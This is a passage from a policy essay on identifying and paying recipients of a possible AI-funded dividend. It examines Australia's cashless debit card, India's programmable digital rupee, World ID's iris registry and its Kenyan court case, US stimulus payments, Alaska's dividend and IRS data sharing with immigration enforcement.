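In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office found the social services department's monitoring and evaluation of the trial "inadequate". The department had not made full use of the records it already had, and the auditors concluded that it was difficult to tell whether social harm had fallen. A second government-funded evaluation, by the University of Adelaide in 2021, found signs that people were drinking less but could not attribute the change to the card alone. In 2022, when the card had been running for six years, the auditors found that the department still had not demonstrated that it was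 meeting its aims.

University researchers led by Greg Marston interviewed more than 100 people for *Hidden Costs* (2020), a study of the card and an older scheme. Many described shame at the checkout and difficulty paying bills, while some found the restrictions useful for budgeting. People with strong complaints may have been more willing to take part, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred than of how common those harms were.

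The most convincing evidence comes from the older scheme, which began in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory in 2007 and reserved half of people's benefits for essentials. The government introduced it in one group of communities after another, so researchers could compare places that already had it with those that did not yet have it. *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities* (Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell, Schurer and Silburn) found that attendance fell by about 5% in the first five months before recovering. *Do welfare restrictions improve child health?* (Doyle, Schurer and Silburn, 2017) found that babies exposed to the scheme before birth weighed over 100 grams less on average.

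Those results are troubling because the scheme was supposed to help children. The researchers think disruption to families' finances may explain them, which fits the recovery in school attendance. The order in which communities joined was not random, and a well-run card might not cause the same disruption. Still, a government that promises better-fed children should check whether it is delivering them, and the 2007 scheme seems not to have done so at first.

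The Labor Party won the May 2022 election after promising to abolish the cashless debit card. Cardholders could leave it from that October, and it ended in March 2023. But the government moved cardholders in the Northern Territory and the Cape York region of Queensland, many of them Aboriginal, to a new SmartCard, which blocks spending on alcohol and gambling as the old card did.

### Writing the restrictions into money

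A central bank can build similar limits into a digital currency. India's digital rupee, which the Reserve Bank of India began testing with the public in December 2022, is official money held in a phone wallet. It normally works like cash, and the holder can send it to anyone, but a government department or bank can also issue it with rules attached.

Suppose a department gives a farmer Rs 5,000 that can buy only fertiliser and expires after 90 days. The money appears in the farmer's wallet labelled with these rules. When the farmer pays a shop, the software checks the shop's registration and the date against the label, and completes the payment only if both fit. The shopkeeper can then receive ordinary digital rupees to spend on anything, including rent, because the restriction is meant only for the farmer. After 90 days, the system can return any unspent money to the department.

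| Limit | What the software needs to know | A likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Which shops are on the approved list | A cheaper shop may not be on it |
| Item | What is in the shopping basket | Small shops may not have suitable tills, and the payer may learn what people buy |
| Expiry date | The date of the purchase | People can't save for something larger |
| Place | Where the shop is | Migrants and travellers can't spend their money |

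An expiry date would stop people from saving up to start a business, as some recipients seem to have done in the Kenyan basic income trial. Governments sometimes favor expiring money because it gets people to spend during a recession, which is a reason to use it for a one-off stimulus but a poor reason to use it for a permanent income.

Limits on how money can be spent sometimes help people get money they would otherwise be denied. In August 2024 Shaktikanta Das, then governor of the Reserve Bank of India, described a pilot of such limits for loans to tenant farmers. These farmers often can't borrow because they have no land title to show a bank. If the loan can buy only farm supplies, the bank can be more confident that the borrower is farming. A tenant who couldn't otherwise borrow might gladly accept that limit.

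India has since applied the idea to food subsidies. In February 2026 the central government launched a pilot in Gujarat that gives ration-card holders their entitlement in digital rupees to spend at ration shops. This could make it harder for dealers to record sales to people who never came, but it wouldn't stop them from handing over too little, as many did in Jharkhand. Only about Rs 10 billion (some $120 million) in digital rupees was in circulation in March 2025, so a national subsidy would test the system at a much larger scale.

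Governments can impose all of these limits without a new currency. Australia used an ordinary debit card, and Brazil blocks welfare recipients at the betting site. But software makes it easier to add rules. The Australian government had to negotiate with shops and replace tills, whereas an official with programmable money might be able to ban another product or shorten an expiry date for millions of people in an afternoon.

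### Is cash misspent?

One argument for restrictions is that they can protect the people around the recipient. If a father spends the rent money on alcohol, his children may lose their home because of a decision they had no say in. Some people with addictions want help resisting them, and someone without cash can more easily refuse a relative who demands it. Taxpayers may also be more willing to fund a benefit if they know it is spent on food.

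In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) give three general reasons why a government might provide a particular good instead of cash: people may make choices they later regret, their choices may affect others, and the state may be able to supply the good more cheaply. They mainly have in mind giving people shares in companies, but the first two are also the usual arguments for a restricted card.

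The strength of these arguments depends on how much cash people waste. In *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, Evans and Popova (2017) reviewed 19 studies of how cash payments affect spending on things like alcohol and tobacco. Almost all found that this spending either fell or did not change significantly. One explanation is that money makes longer-term plans feel possible, so a parent who can now afford school fees has more reason to spend less on alcohol. However, most of these studies were in poor countries and measured averages, and people may under-report how much they drink.

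An average can also hide a small group in serious trouble. Dobkin and Puller (2007), in *The effects of government transfers on monthly cycles in drug abuse, hospitalization and mortality*, found that drug-related hospital admissions in California rose sharply at the start of the month, when disability benefits arrived. A payment can be dangerous for some people with addictions. The study supports giving them smaller, more frequent payments or a voluntary card more than it supports restricting everyone.

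Even a strict card may not stop someone who is determined to drink. A cardholder could buy A$100 of groceries for a neighbour in exchange for A$70 in cash, then spend the cash on alcohol. The household would also lose the remaining A$30. People with the strongest addictions are the most likely to accept that loss, and their families are the ones the card is supposed to protect.

A compulsory card for everyone who receives a dividend would therefore be hard to justify. A voluntary card is much easier to defend, and so is a temporary restriction on a particular person when there is evidence of harm and a right to appeal. A government that wants to go further should have to show that the restriction works, which Australia's government did not do in six years.

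### Would people living on a dividend have any leverage?

Arguments about cards and kiosks assume that the government wants something from recipients, such as their votes or sobriety. A more worrying possibility for an AI dividend is that governments and companies would need nothing from recipients.

Trammell and Ho lay out the argument before replying to it. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. These workers could also organise, and if a government refused them the vote or a pension, they could strike and cost the owners money. States also needed the taxes that workers paid. If AI systems come to do nearly all the work, a strike would cost the owners little and most tax would come from a few companies. People would then depend on payments they had no economic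 means to defend.

Even without cruel intentions, a government in a budget crisis has to disappoint somebody, and it might find it easiest to cut payments to people who can do little in response.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Essentially every rich country already pays large sums to people whose labour the economy doesn't value highly, including disabled people and "especially the elderly". Retired people can't threaten to strike, but pensions have lasted for generations. Trammell and Ho compare the arrangement to taxes. A rich person who stops paying faces a legal system funded by the other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would face it too. In principle, such an arrangement could indefinitely support people who don't work.

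This is a good reply to the claim that transfers must collapse once recipients stop working, but it is less reassuring about a world where hardly anyone works. Today's pensioners have working children who would otherwise have to support them, and most workers expect to grow old and collect a pension themselves. Many pensioners also feel they earned the money by paying in for decades. An owner of AI companies would have none of these reasons to support a 30-year-old who has never had a job. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee, such as owning shares directly, which would give them votes and dividends wherever the company moved.

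The comparison with pensions leaves out a problem seen in Venezuela, where the payments gave the ruling party leverage because they continued and reached most of the population. A threat to withhold food works only on someone who usually gets it. A guarantee that an AI dividend will continue would therefore protect people only if it also prevented the payer from choosing which individuals get it.

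Venezuela's government also relied largely on oil revenue, so it needed its citizens' taxes less than most governments do. In that respect it looks like an early version of a state funded by AI. Norway has oil wealth too, but it pays for public services without tracking who votes. The Venezuelan government had begun jailing opponents and stripping the elected legislature of its powers before the card was in wide use. The card gave an increasingly authoritarian government another tool, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it made the government authoritarian.

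Australia required working-age people on benefits to use the card but exempted people on the age pension, who vote in large numbers and whom the public tends to see as deserving. Pensions are therefore too favourable a precedent for an AI dividend, whose recipients would be more like unemployed people. However, the 17,000 cardholders were a tiny minority in a country of 26 million. If nearly every voter received the dividend, a party that proposed to restrict it would be threatening its own supporters' money.

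That protection depends on elections that can remove a government. Australian voters chose a party that had promised to end the card, and it ended within ten months, although a similar card remained for some of the people with the least political influence. Venezuelans voted against Maduro in 2024, but he stayed in office. Neither case shows whether free elections would survive if the economy no longer needed most people's work, because both economies still needed it.

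## World ID: a private register of unique humans

Letting someone else keep the list of recipients might stop a government from using a dividend to influence people's behaviour. World ID is a private register meant to list every human exactly once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it in 2019 as Worldcoin, and the company Tools for Humanity develops it. People enrol by looking into the Orb, a sphere that photographs their eyes and face. They receive a proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a human who has enrolled only once.

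### From basic income to business security

The founders originally planned to scan people's eyes and pay them a basic income in the project's own cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2023). When the system launched in July 2023, Altman and Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, hoped it would "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI", or universal basic income (Blania and Altman, 2023, *Introducing Worldcoin*).

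The project created the tokens that people have received so far, rather than funding them from AI profits, and they are worth whatever buyers will pay. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the price in October 2026 was about 95% below its peak. At that price, a dividend fixed at the number of tokens worth $85 at the peak would be worth about $4. A payer could avoid this by using World ID to identify people and paying them in ordinary money.

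The founders now talk much less about basic income. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company's June 2026 strategy leaves it out and focuses on charging businesses to check that their users are human. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, had already complained in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* that the project's purpose kept changing. This shift is a good reason to doubt that World itself will pay a dividend, but another payer could still use the register.

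About 17.9 million people had enrolled in World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Larger totals usually include people who installed the app but never visited an Orb. In April 2025, the project counted 26.1 million IDs but only 12.35 million verified people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. The verified total grew by about 5.5 million over the following year. At that pace, the company would take about another 177 years to reach its original goal of a billion people.

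### From an eye to a payment

Enrolling and claiming money would take six steps. The first five come from World's descriptions and WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of the project's technical white paper.

1. The Orb takes infrared pictures of both irises, the coloured rings around the pupils.
2. Software finds each iris, ignores eyelids and lashes, and unrolls the ring into a rectangle. This reduces the effect of pupil size and head tilt.
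3. Filters look for lines and edges at points across the rectangle and record the results as ones and zeros. The result is an iris code more than 10,000 digits long.
4. Several computers compare the new code with every code already on the register.
5. If none matches, the person's phone receives a credential, which is essentially a secret number. The phone also keeps an encrypted copy of the pictures, and the Orb deletes its own.
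6. To claim a payment, the phone uses the secret number to prove that its owner is on the register and has not already claimed.

The comparison in step four measures the share of digits that differ between two codes. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, much as two long series of coin tosses would. Codes from two pictures of the same eye also differ, because lighting and eyelashes change between visits, but usually in less than 30% of their digits. The software treats two codes as a match if the difference is below a threshold, such as 38%.

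No single computer needs to hold a whole iris code. For example, two computers can store the number 7 between them if one holds a random number, such as 62, and the other holds −55. The two numbers add up to 7, but neither reveals anything about it alone. Computers can also do arithmetic on such fragments and combine only the final answer, a method called multi-party computation. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes how to do this for millions of iris codes. Outside organisations now help to run the comparisons, including a university in Germany and another in South Korea, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). If enough of these organisations pooled their fragments, they could rebuild the codes, and people cannot replace their irises.

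In 2025 this system could make 50 million comparisons a second. It could check a newcomer against 17.9 million people in under half a second, and against 8 billion in less than three minutes. But enrolling 8 billion people would take about 32 billion billion comparisons, or 20,000 years at that speed. Finishing in ten years would require about 2,000 times as much computing power.

Step six uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The phone proves that its user holds the secret number for one of the entries on the list, without revealing which entry. It also combines the secret number with a label such as "June 2027 dividend" to produce a code called a nullifier. The same person always gets the same nullifier for June, so the payer can refuse a second claim. July's label produces a different nullifier, which the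 payer cannot connect to June's.

This offers much more privacy than Aadhaar, which uses the same number for a person in every database. But recipients who ask to be paid into a bank account under their own name still reveal their identity to the payer.

### Why a bigger register refuses more honest people

If *n* people are enrolled and each comparison has a chance *p* of falsely matching a newcomer to someone else, the expected number of false matches is about *n* × *p*. One false match is enough for the newcomer to be wrongly refused, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

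The table uses three published rates. John Daugman, the computer scientist who invented iris codes, reported the first rate, which is for a single eye. The second is an upper limit from his *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), which used 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme and a stricter threshold. The third is WorldDAO's figure for the Orb, which uses both eyes.

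| People already enrolled | 1.1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10 refused | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 17.9 million (World ID in April 2026) | 6 in 7 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 342 million (the United States) | nearly everyone | 1 in 585 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 8 billion (the world) | nearly everyone | 1 in 26 | 1 in 5,000 |

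The total number of wrongful refusals grows even faster, roughly with the square of the register's size, because each person who enrols could be falsely matched with anyone who enrols later. At a false match rate of 1 in 200 billion, a register would wrongly refuse only two or three people by the time it reached a million, but nearly 160 million by the time it reached 8 billion. Even at a rate of 1 in 40 trillion, it would wrongly refuse about 800,000 people by the time it reached 8 billion.

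The 1 in 40 trillion figure needs better evidence. The project's test used pictures of 303 people and made no mistakes in 2.5 million comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the test could rule out error rates above about 1 in 830,000, which is far higher than 1 in 40 trillion. Because the comparisons reuse the same 303 people, the test is even weaker evidence than that. The figure seems to come from theory instead. WorldDAO gives a 1.6 in 10 million chance that codes from two different eyes fall below the threshold, and squaring that chance gives almost exactly 1 in 40 trillion. This assumes that an error on one eye makes an error on the other no more likely, but a blurred scan could affect both.

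Daugman makes a good case in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that operators of large registers can keep false matches rare by tightening the threshold slightly, though this lets more people enrol twice. Requiring both eyes to match involves the same trade-off, because a cheat gets a second ID if the software misses the match on either eye. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the most accurate program missed about 1 in 175 true matches when its false-match rate was 1 in 100,000. If it missed matches at that rate on each eye, about 1 in 88 people who tried to enrol again would succeed. Unlike the risk of wrongful refusal, this risk does not grow with the register, because a cheat has to avoid matching only one earlier scan.

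The same threshold may also work less well for some populations. *Ethnicity and Iris Uniqueness* found that iris codes varied less in a West African sample, which makes false matches more likely. A very small change in the threshold would correct this, but the operators of a global register would first have to check for the problem.

When a state register flags two people as the same, an official can compare their names, photographs and birth certificates. World ID collects no names or documents, so a new applicant wrongly flagged as already registered would find it much harder to prove the mistake. Some people also have eye conditions that prevent a usable scan. A dividend scheme would need another way to pay both groups, which would probably involve the kind of documents World ID was meant to avoid.

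### Kenya and the price of consent

Kenya's data protection regulator discovered in March 2022 that Tools for Humanity was collecting Kenyans' biometric data without registering. It told the company in June to restrict its processing, but the company's lawyers replied in September that their clients would continue, according to the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025).

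The public launch followed in July 2023. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans enrolled within a week, making up about a quarter of all users worldwide. Each received tokens worth about Sh7,000 ($50), equal to three and a half months of the state's Inua Jamii cash benefit. In August the government suspended the scans, and a Nairobi court stopped the company from processing new data until the case had been heard (JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)).

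The company argued that people had taken part voluntarily and that it had submitted an impact assessment. The lack of such an assessment had also halted Kenya's own digital ID. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against the company. She found that the companies had not carried out a proper assessment, had sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected, and had not obtained valid consent. She ordered them to delete the data within seven days and barred them from scanning Kenyans again without an adequate assessment or in exchange for cryptocurrency.

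Aburili thought the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for people who did not know their rights. On its own, this argument is debatable, because adults accept money for many risky things, including medical trials. But consent would have been invalid even without payment, because the companies had failed to explain the risks and some Orb operators had accepted the terms on users' behalf.

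The regulator has since confirmed that the company erased the data from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*. The Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case, welcomed the deletion. Erasing the data protects those Kenyans' privacy, but a register cannot recognise people whose codes it has deleted, so in principle they could enrol again elsewhere as new people. Any register of unique humans faces this conflict between letting people remove their data and stopping them from claiming twice.

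Other authorities have reached similar conclusions. Torpey reports that the Philippines ordered the company to stop in October 2025 because its tokens exerted "undue influence" on users. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected to the collection of face and iris images itself as "unnecessary and excessive", a concern that ending the payments would not resolve. Spain and Portugal ordered halts in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. Fortune (2025) also reported investigations in Germany and Argentina. World still operates in some countries where regulators have scrutinised it, including Germany.

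An AI dividend that required an iris scan would be a much stronger inducement than the Kenyan tokens, since it might pay $85 every month instead of about $50 once. Under Aburili's reasoning, the payer would have to give people another way to claim. Alternatively, it could ask parliament for a law requiring the scan, as India did for food rations, but that would involve the state again.

### Can a private register avoid state control?

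Blania told Reuters in 2023 that no single entity could control or shut down World IDs, because the project could store them on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly (Basic Income Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto UBI project*). This may be true of the ledger, but a government can still stop new enrolments, because Orbs need premises and staff. Authorities in several countries have done so by stopping Orbs from scanning, though people there who already had IDs might still be able to use them.

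World ID frees people from one kind of state control. A Kenyan Nubian could enrol without satisfying a vetting committee, and a Brazilian could enrol without knowing their date of birth. This would be a big advantage for a global dividend paid to every human. World ID is much less useful for a national dividend, because the credential does not show whether someone is a citizen or resident. The payer would have to check that with a government document, which would again exclude people without papers.

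Private individuals, as well as government agencies, might take control of someone's money. A relative could take the phone, or a broker could offer a poor family cash now for the right to collect its future payments. World's main defence against borrowed phones is a face check. It compares a new selfie with the picture from the Orb, and runs on the phone so the pictures don't have to leave it, according to Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024). This should stop someone from using a stolen phone, and could stop families from collecting for the dead if the payer required it for every claim. It would not stop a broker who paid the real owner to take a selfie each month.

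### Replacing a lost or stolen ID

People can replace a lost, stolen or sold ID by returning to an Orb, which checks their eyes, cancels the old ID and issues a new one. WorldDAO argues that this also makes buying IDs less profitable, since the seller can cancel the ID after taking the money. But this works only if the seller is free to visit an Orb. A woman whose husband controls her phone may not be able to go without him. Someone who enrolled in a country that has since banned Orbs would have to travel abroad.

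Letting people replace their IDs also makes it hard to pay each person a dividend exactly once. Worldcoin's developer guide *World ID Reset* says that a person can reset their ID every 14 days and will then look like a new user to any app. A recipient could claim June's $85, reset their ID and claim again with a different nullifier. The payer could prevent this by accepting only IDs that were on the register on 1 June. But someone whose phone broke on 2 June, and who had to reset their ID before claiming, would then lose that month's money. The payer could not check whether it had already paid them, because the system hides which claims belong to which person. Linking the new ID to the old one would solve this but reduce privacy somewhat.

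### Dependence on one company

Tools for Humanity is a for-profit company, which Altman chaired in 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that the project could not easily become independent of the company because it needed the company's proprietary Orb, which then cost thousands of dollars. The outside organisations that now help to compare codes reduce this dependence, but they have to trust the Orb because they cannot tell whether a code came from a real eye. If someone corrupted an Orb and enrolled a thousand people who did not exist, the zero-knowledge proofs would help to hide the fake claims.

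Altman would also have a conflict of interest if OpenAI helped to fund the dividend, because he would lead one of the companies that owed the money and have a stake in the one that decided who counted as a person. A government that used World ID could reduce this risk by having independent engineers inspect the Orbs and by accepting other forms of proof.

The company's priorities could also change after people had come to rely on it. It laid off staff in June 2026, and its head of information security and its head of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). Its new strategy concentrates on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea and cuts back in most other markets. That makes sense for a company selling security to businesses,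 but a global dividend that started with the poorest communities would need Orbs in many of the places where the company is scaling back.

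## The United States: paying everyone from tax and residency records

The leading proposals for an AI dividend are American, but the United States has no national biometric ID. It identifies people mainly by their Social Security number, nine digits printed on a card with no photograph. Even so, the federal government used tax returns to find and pay most of the population three times during the pandemic, and Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982 to residents who apply.

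### How the tax agency found people in 2020

The CARES Act became law on 27 March 2020. It gave up to $1,200 to each adult and $500 to each child under 17, with less for individuals earning over $75,000. Later laws added payments of up to $600 and $1,400 a person. Legally, each payment was an advance on a tax credit, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was responsible for delivering it.

The IRS started with people's 2018 or 2019 tax returns. A return lists a household's Social Security numbers, income, children and address, and often a bank account for refunds, so one document was enough to identify people, decide what they were due and pay them. The government could use pension records for retired people who didn't file. Other non-filers had to enter their details in the online non-filer tool. Anyone still unpaid could claim the money on their next tax return.

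Paying from existing records was very fast for people already in them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the first payments went out 14 days after the law passed. By 21 May the IRS had made more than 157 million payments and calculated about 98% of them correctly. TIGTA's *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022) gives a total of 161.9 million first-round payments by the end of the year, so 97% had gone out by 21 May. Over three rounds, the government paid $931 billion to about 165 million Americans, according to *Stimulus Checks* (2022), a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office.

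The best-known mistake was sending $1.4 billion to more than a million dead people. Tax Notes' *Chief Counsel Advice Enabled Stimulus for the Dead, GAO Says* (2020) traces this to the IRS's lawyers, who had read the law as allowing payments to people who had filed a recent return. That was only about 0.5% of what the IRS had paid out by late May, and many more living people went unpaid.

### People who filed no tax return

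In April 2020 the Treasury estimated that 14 million people who didn't normally file returns had not received their payments. By 31 July, 5.3 million people had used the non-filer tool, according to *GAO*, an Associated Press story carried by WISH-TV. The tool had reached at most 38% of the 14 million, leaving at least 8.7 million who might still be owed a payment.

The non-filer tool also left children out of the calculation for 445,000 people, who missed the extra $500 per child. New America (2022), a think tank, estimated that the tool had blocked as many as 6 million people from filing a tax return and claiming other credits. The tool submitted a minimal return for the user, so IRS computers could reject a later, full return as a duplicate. A parent who used it to get $1,200 quickly might then have struggled to claim a larger credit.

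The government contacted around 9 million possible non-filers later in 2020. The following spring, auditors still found about 10 million people who seemed to be owed money.

| Problem with the first two rounds | Number affected |
|---|---|
| No payment in 2020, and no tax return filed by late May 2021 | nearly 6.9 million people |
| Filed a return but did not claim money that seemed to be due | about 3.1 million people |
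| Prepaid debit cards not activated by September 2021 | 527,443 cards, worth $483.8 million |

TIGTA calls the people in the first two rows "potentially eligible", and some of them had died during 2020. Its auditors asked the IRS to write to the 6.9 million, but the IRS refused, saying that it had already publicised the payments and nobody was obliged to claim. It also refused to pay the 3.1 million automatically, because it assumed they knew they had already been paid or didn't qualify. The auditors, who had checked the returns, disagreed. This second refusal is hard to defend, since the IRS was automatically correcting other people's returns that year after a change to the tax on unemployment benefits.

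People without bank details on file got a paper cheque or a prepaid debit card. The IRS had never paid them by card before, and some threw the card away because they didn't know what it was. When 75,395 people with unused cards claimed the money on their tax returns, the IRS turned them down because its records showed it had already paid them. The cards stayed valid for three years, and anyone who didn't contact the card company might have to wait that long to claim again.

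A reminder letter in March 2021 seems to have helped, since people activated about 506,000 cards that month. There was no comparison group, and 72% of people whose claims the IRS had refused still hadn't activated their cards by July. But that many activations are a good reason to think that writing to the 6.9 million would have justified the cost of postage.

The law itself also left people out. A 17-year-old living with their parents got nothing in the first two rounds, because they were too old for the child payment and dependants could not claim their own. A citizen who filed jointly with a spouse who had no Social Security number initially got nothing, unless one of them was in the military. Congress reversed that rule in December 2020. A dividend could use tax returns to identify recipients without copying these rules.

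Payments should be faster now. About 98% of taxpayers who got refunds in 2026 received them by direct deposit, according to the *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. But getting help has become harder. The number of fully staffed help centres fell from 102 to 42 in a year, and the IRS takes an average of 600 days to resolve identity theft cases.

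Identity theft is the main weakness of a system without biometrics, because a thief who knows someone's Social Security number can file a return in their name. If a dividend of $85 a month stopped during a 600-day investigation, the victim would miss about 20 payments, or $1,700. The government could keep paying the person while it investigated, but it might sometimes pay the thief as well.

### Alaska's yearly application

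Alaskans apply for their dividend between January and March each year, and parents apply for their children. Applicants must have lived in the state for all of the previous calendar year and intend to stay, so someone who moved to Anchorage in February 2025 would first qualify for the 2027 dividend. People who were away for more than 180 days of the qualifying year usually don't get the dividend, with exceptions for reasons such as military service, study and medical treatment. Citizens, permanent residents and refugees can qualify, but people imprisoned for a felony during that year cannot.

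Alaska first planned to pay people more the longer they had lived there. The US Supreme Court rejected that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and the state has paid everyone the same amount since.

Chilkat Valley News reported that in 2025 people who had applied online, chosen direct deposit and received approval by 18 September were paid first, on 2 October. Others were paid later.

Alaska makes everybody reapply every year, which keeps its list reasonably current because people who have died drop off at the next round. Kenya's cash programme kept paying people until somebody reported their death. But people who forget Alaska's deadline, or can't manage the form, lose a whole year's money. If 1% of Americans missed the deadline for a national dividend, 3.4 million people would go unpaid.

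The obvious way to cheat is to leave Alaska and keep claiming the dividend as a resident. A fingerprint scanner would not catch this, because the applicant is a real person using their own name. Alaska checks other records, takes tips from the public, and punishes deliberate lies with a fine of up to $3,000 and the loss of the next five dividends. The number of people caught is a poor measure of how many cheat, because it leaves out those who were not detected.

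The dividend has survived for more than four decades with these checks, which is good evidence that voters will tolerate whatever fraud remains. But a false claim in 2025 was worth only $1,000. If an AI dividend reached the $3,000 a month that Diamandis predicts, a false claim would be worth $36,000 a year, 36 times as much, and Alaska's checks might not be enough.

Since 2017, Alaska has also used the application data to register eligible applicants to vote automatically unless they opt out, a policy voters approved in a referendum. This is among the most benign forms of function creep, because the public chose it and anyone can decline. It also shows how useful a yearly list of nearly every resident is to the rest of the government.

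### How Alaska's politicians cut the dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on an ordinary law that sets a formula based on the fund's earnings. The state followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the money annually, regardless of the formula.

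The legislature has negotiated the amount ever since. In 2025 the state paid $1,000 per person, compared with about $3,900 under the formula, according to *Politicized?*, an article on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska. The difference helped pay for schools and other services in a state with no income tax, so residents still got some benefit from the money. But every recipient lost the same amount, which was a much larger share of income for poor families than for rich ones.

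In April 2026, with oil prices high, an Alaska House committee added a dividend of roughly $3,800 to the state budget (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). Five days later the full House passed $1,500 (KMXT, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). The final deal was $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*). The amount fell by more than two-thirds in about six weeks, so residents couldn't have known what to expect.

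The governor can reduce or strike out a budget item but cannot increase one (Alaska Public Media, 2025). The governor can therefore lower the dividend alone, unless enough legislators vote to override the veto, but has to persuade both chambers to raise it.

Must Read Alaska argues that politicians pay more in election years. Including energy relief, the average payment was about $1,760 in the five election years from 2018 to 2026 and $1,230 in the five odd-numbered years from 2017 to 2025. Most of the gap comes from 2022, when oil prices soared and the state paid $3,284. Without that year, the election-year average is about $1,370. In 2020, also an election year, the state paid only $992. The theory is plausible, but ten payments are too few to separate the effect of elections from that of oil prices.

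The Sanders bill has the same weakness, because Congress would decide on the payments each year.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

People who can't get a Social Security number can pay U.S. taxes with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN). The IRS issues ITINs regardless of immigration status, and about 5 million were active in October 2025, according to TIGTA's *Assessment of the IRS's Individual Taxpayer Identification Number Program* (2026). For years, the government assured ITIN holders that it would not share their tax data with immigration enforcement. In April 2025, the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to share it, according to a Brookings timeline.

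Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the current addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes how it matched most of them:

1. ICE sent a file with fields for each person's name, taxpayer number and address.
2. The IRS checked that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a zip code. It did not check the rest of the address.
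3. If the name and taxpayer number matched its own records, it sent ICE the person's last known address.

This method produced 90% of the addresses that the IRS disclosed. Some of ICE's entries had no street name or gave the address as "Unknown Address". The IRS later admitted that up to 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed, or as many as 2,400, might have had such incomplete entries.

The law allows this kind of disclosure for criminal investigations, but the requesting agency has to supply the person's address, and the information can go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. The address requirement limits speculative searches, because an agency has to know something about a person before it can ask for more. The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the roughly 47,000 responses, and one person could hardly have been working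 directly on that many criminal cases.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement to share taxpayer data with ICE, because tax law probably lets the IRS disclose an address after a valid request. But in September the same court upheld an order blocking the way the IRS had carried it out. The court found that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the law and warned officials that they could face criminal penalties for willful disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

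A judge in Massachusetts had separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already held. The government appealed, arguing that the law requires the IRS to disclose them ("shall disclose"), as Thomson Reuters reported in August. At a hearing in October, appeals judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns (Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). The appeals court does not seem to have ruled since. ICE has said it did not use the data to deport anyone.

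These rulings leave tax records with limited protection. ICE can still get an address if an investigator on a criminal case makes a proper request. Making 1.28 million such requests would take an enormous amount of work, so requiring them individually protects most people. Congress could remove that requirement by changing the law, and a new dividend agency's records would lack this protection unless Congress extended it to them.

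The government has also sought welfare records. In May 2025, the Department of Agriculture told states to hand over the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who had applied for food assistance since January 2020. It wanted the data for a legitimate purpose, finding fraud and duplicate claims, but many states feared that the data would also go to immigration officials. Some states complied, but more than 20 sued, and that October a federal judge in California stopped the department from withholding money from them for refusing.

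### Did people stop filing?

Tax preparers who serve immigrants report losing many clients. A firm in Maryland lost more than 550 regular clients, about 15% of its customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Worried about exposure to ICE, more immigrants hold off filing taxes* (2026). At a Massachusetts non-profit, filings by ITIN holders fell by 25% in 2025, to just over 100, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). Applications for new ITINs there fell to 35, a quarter of the previous year's number. The non-profit is suing to stop the data sharing, so it has an interest in showing harm.

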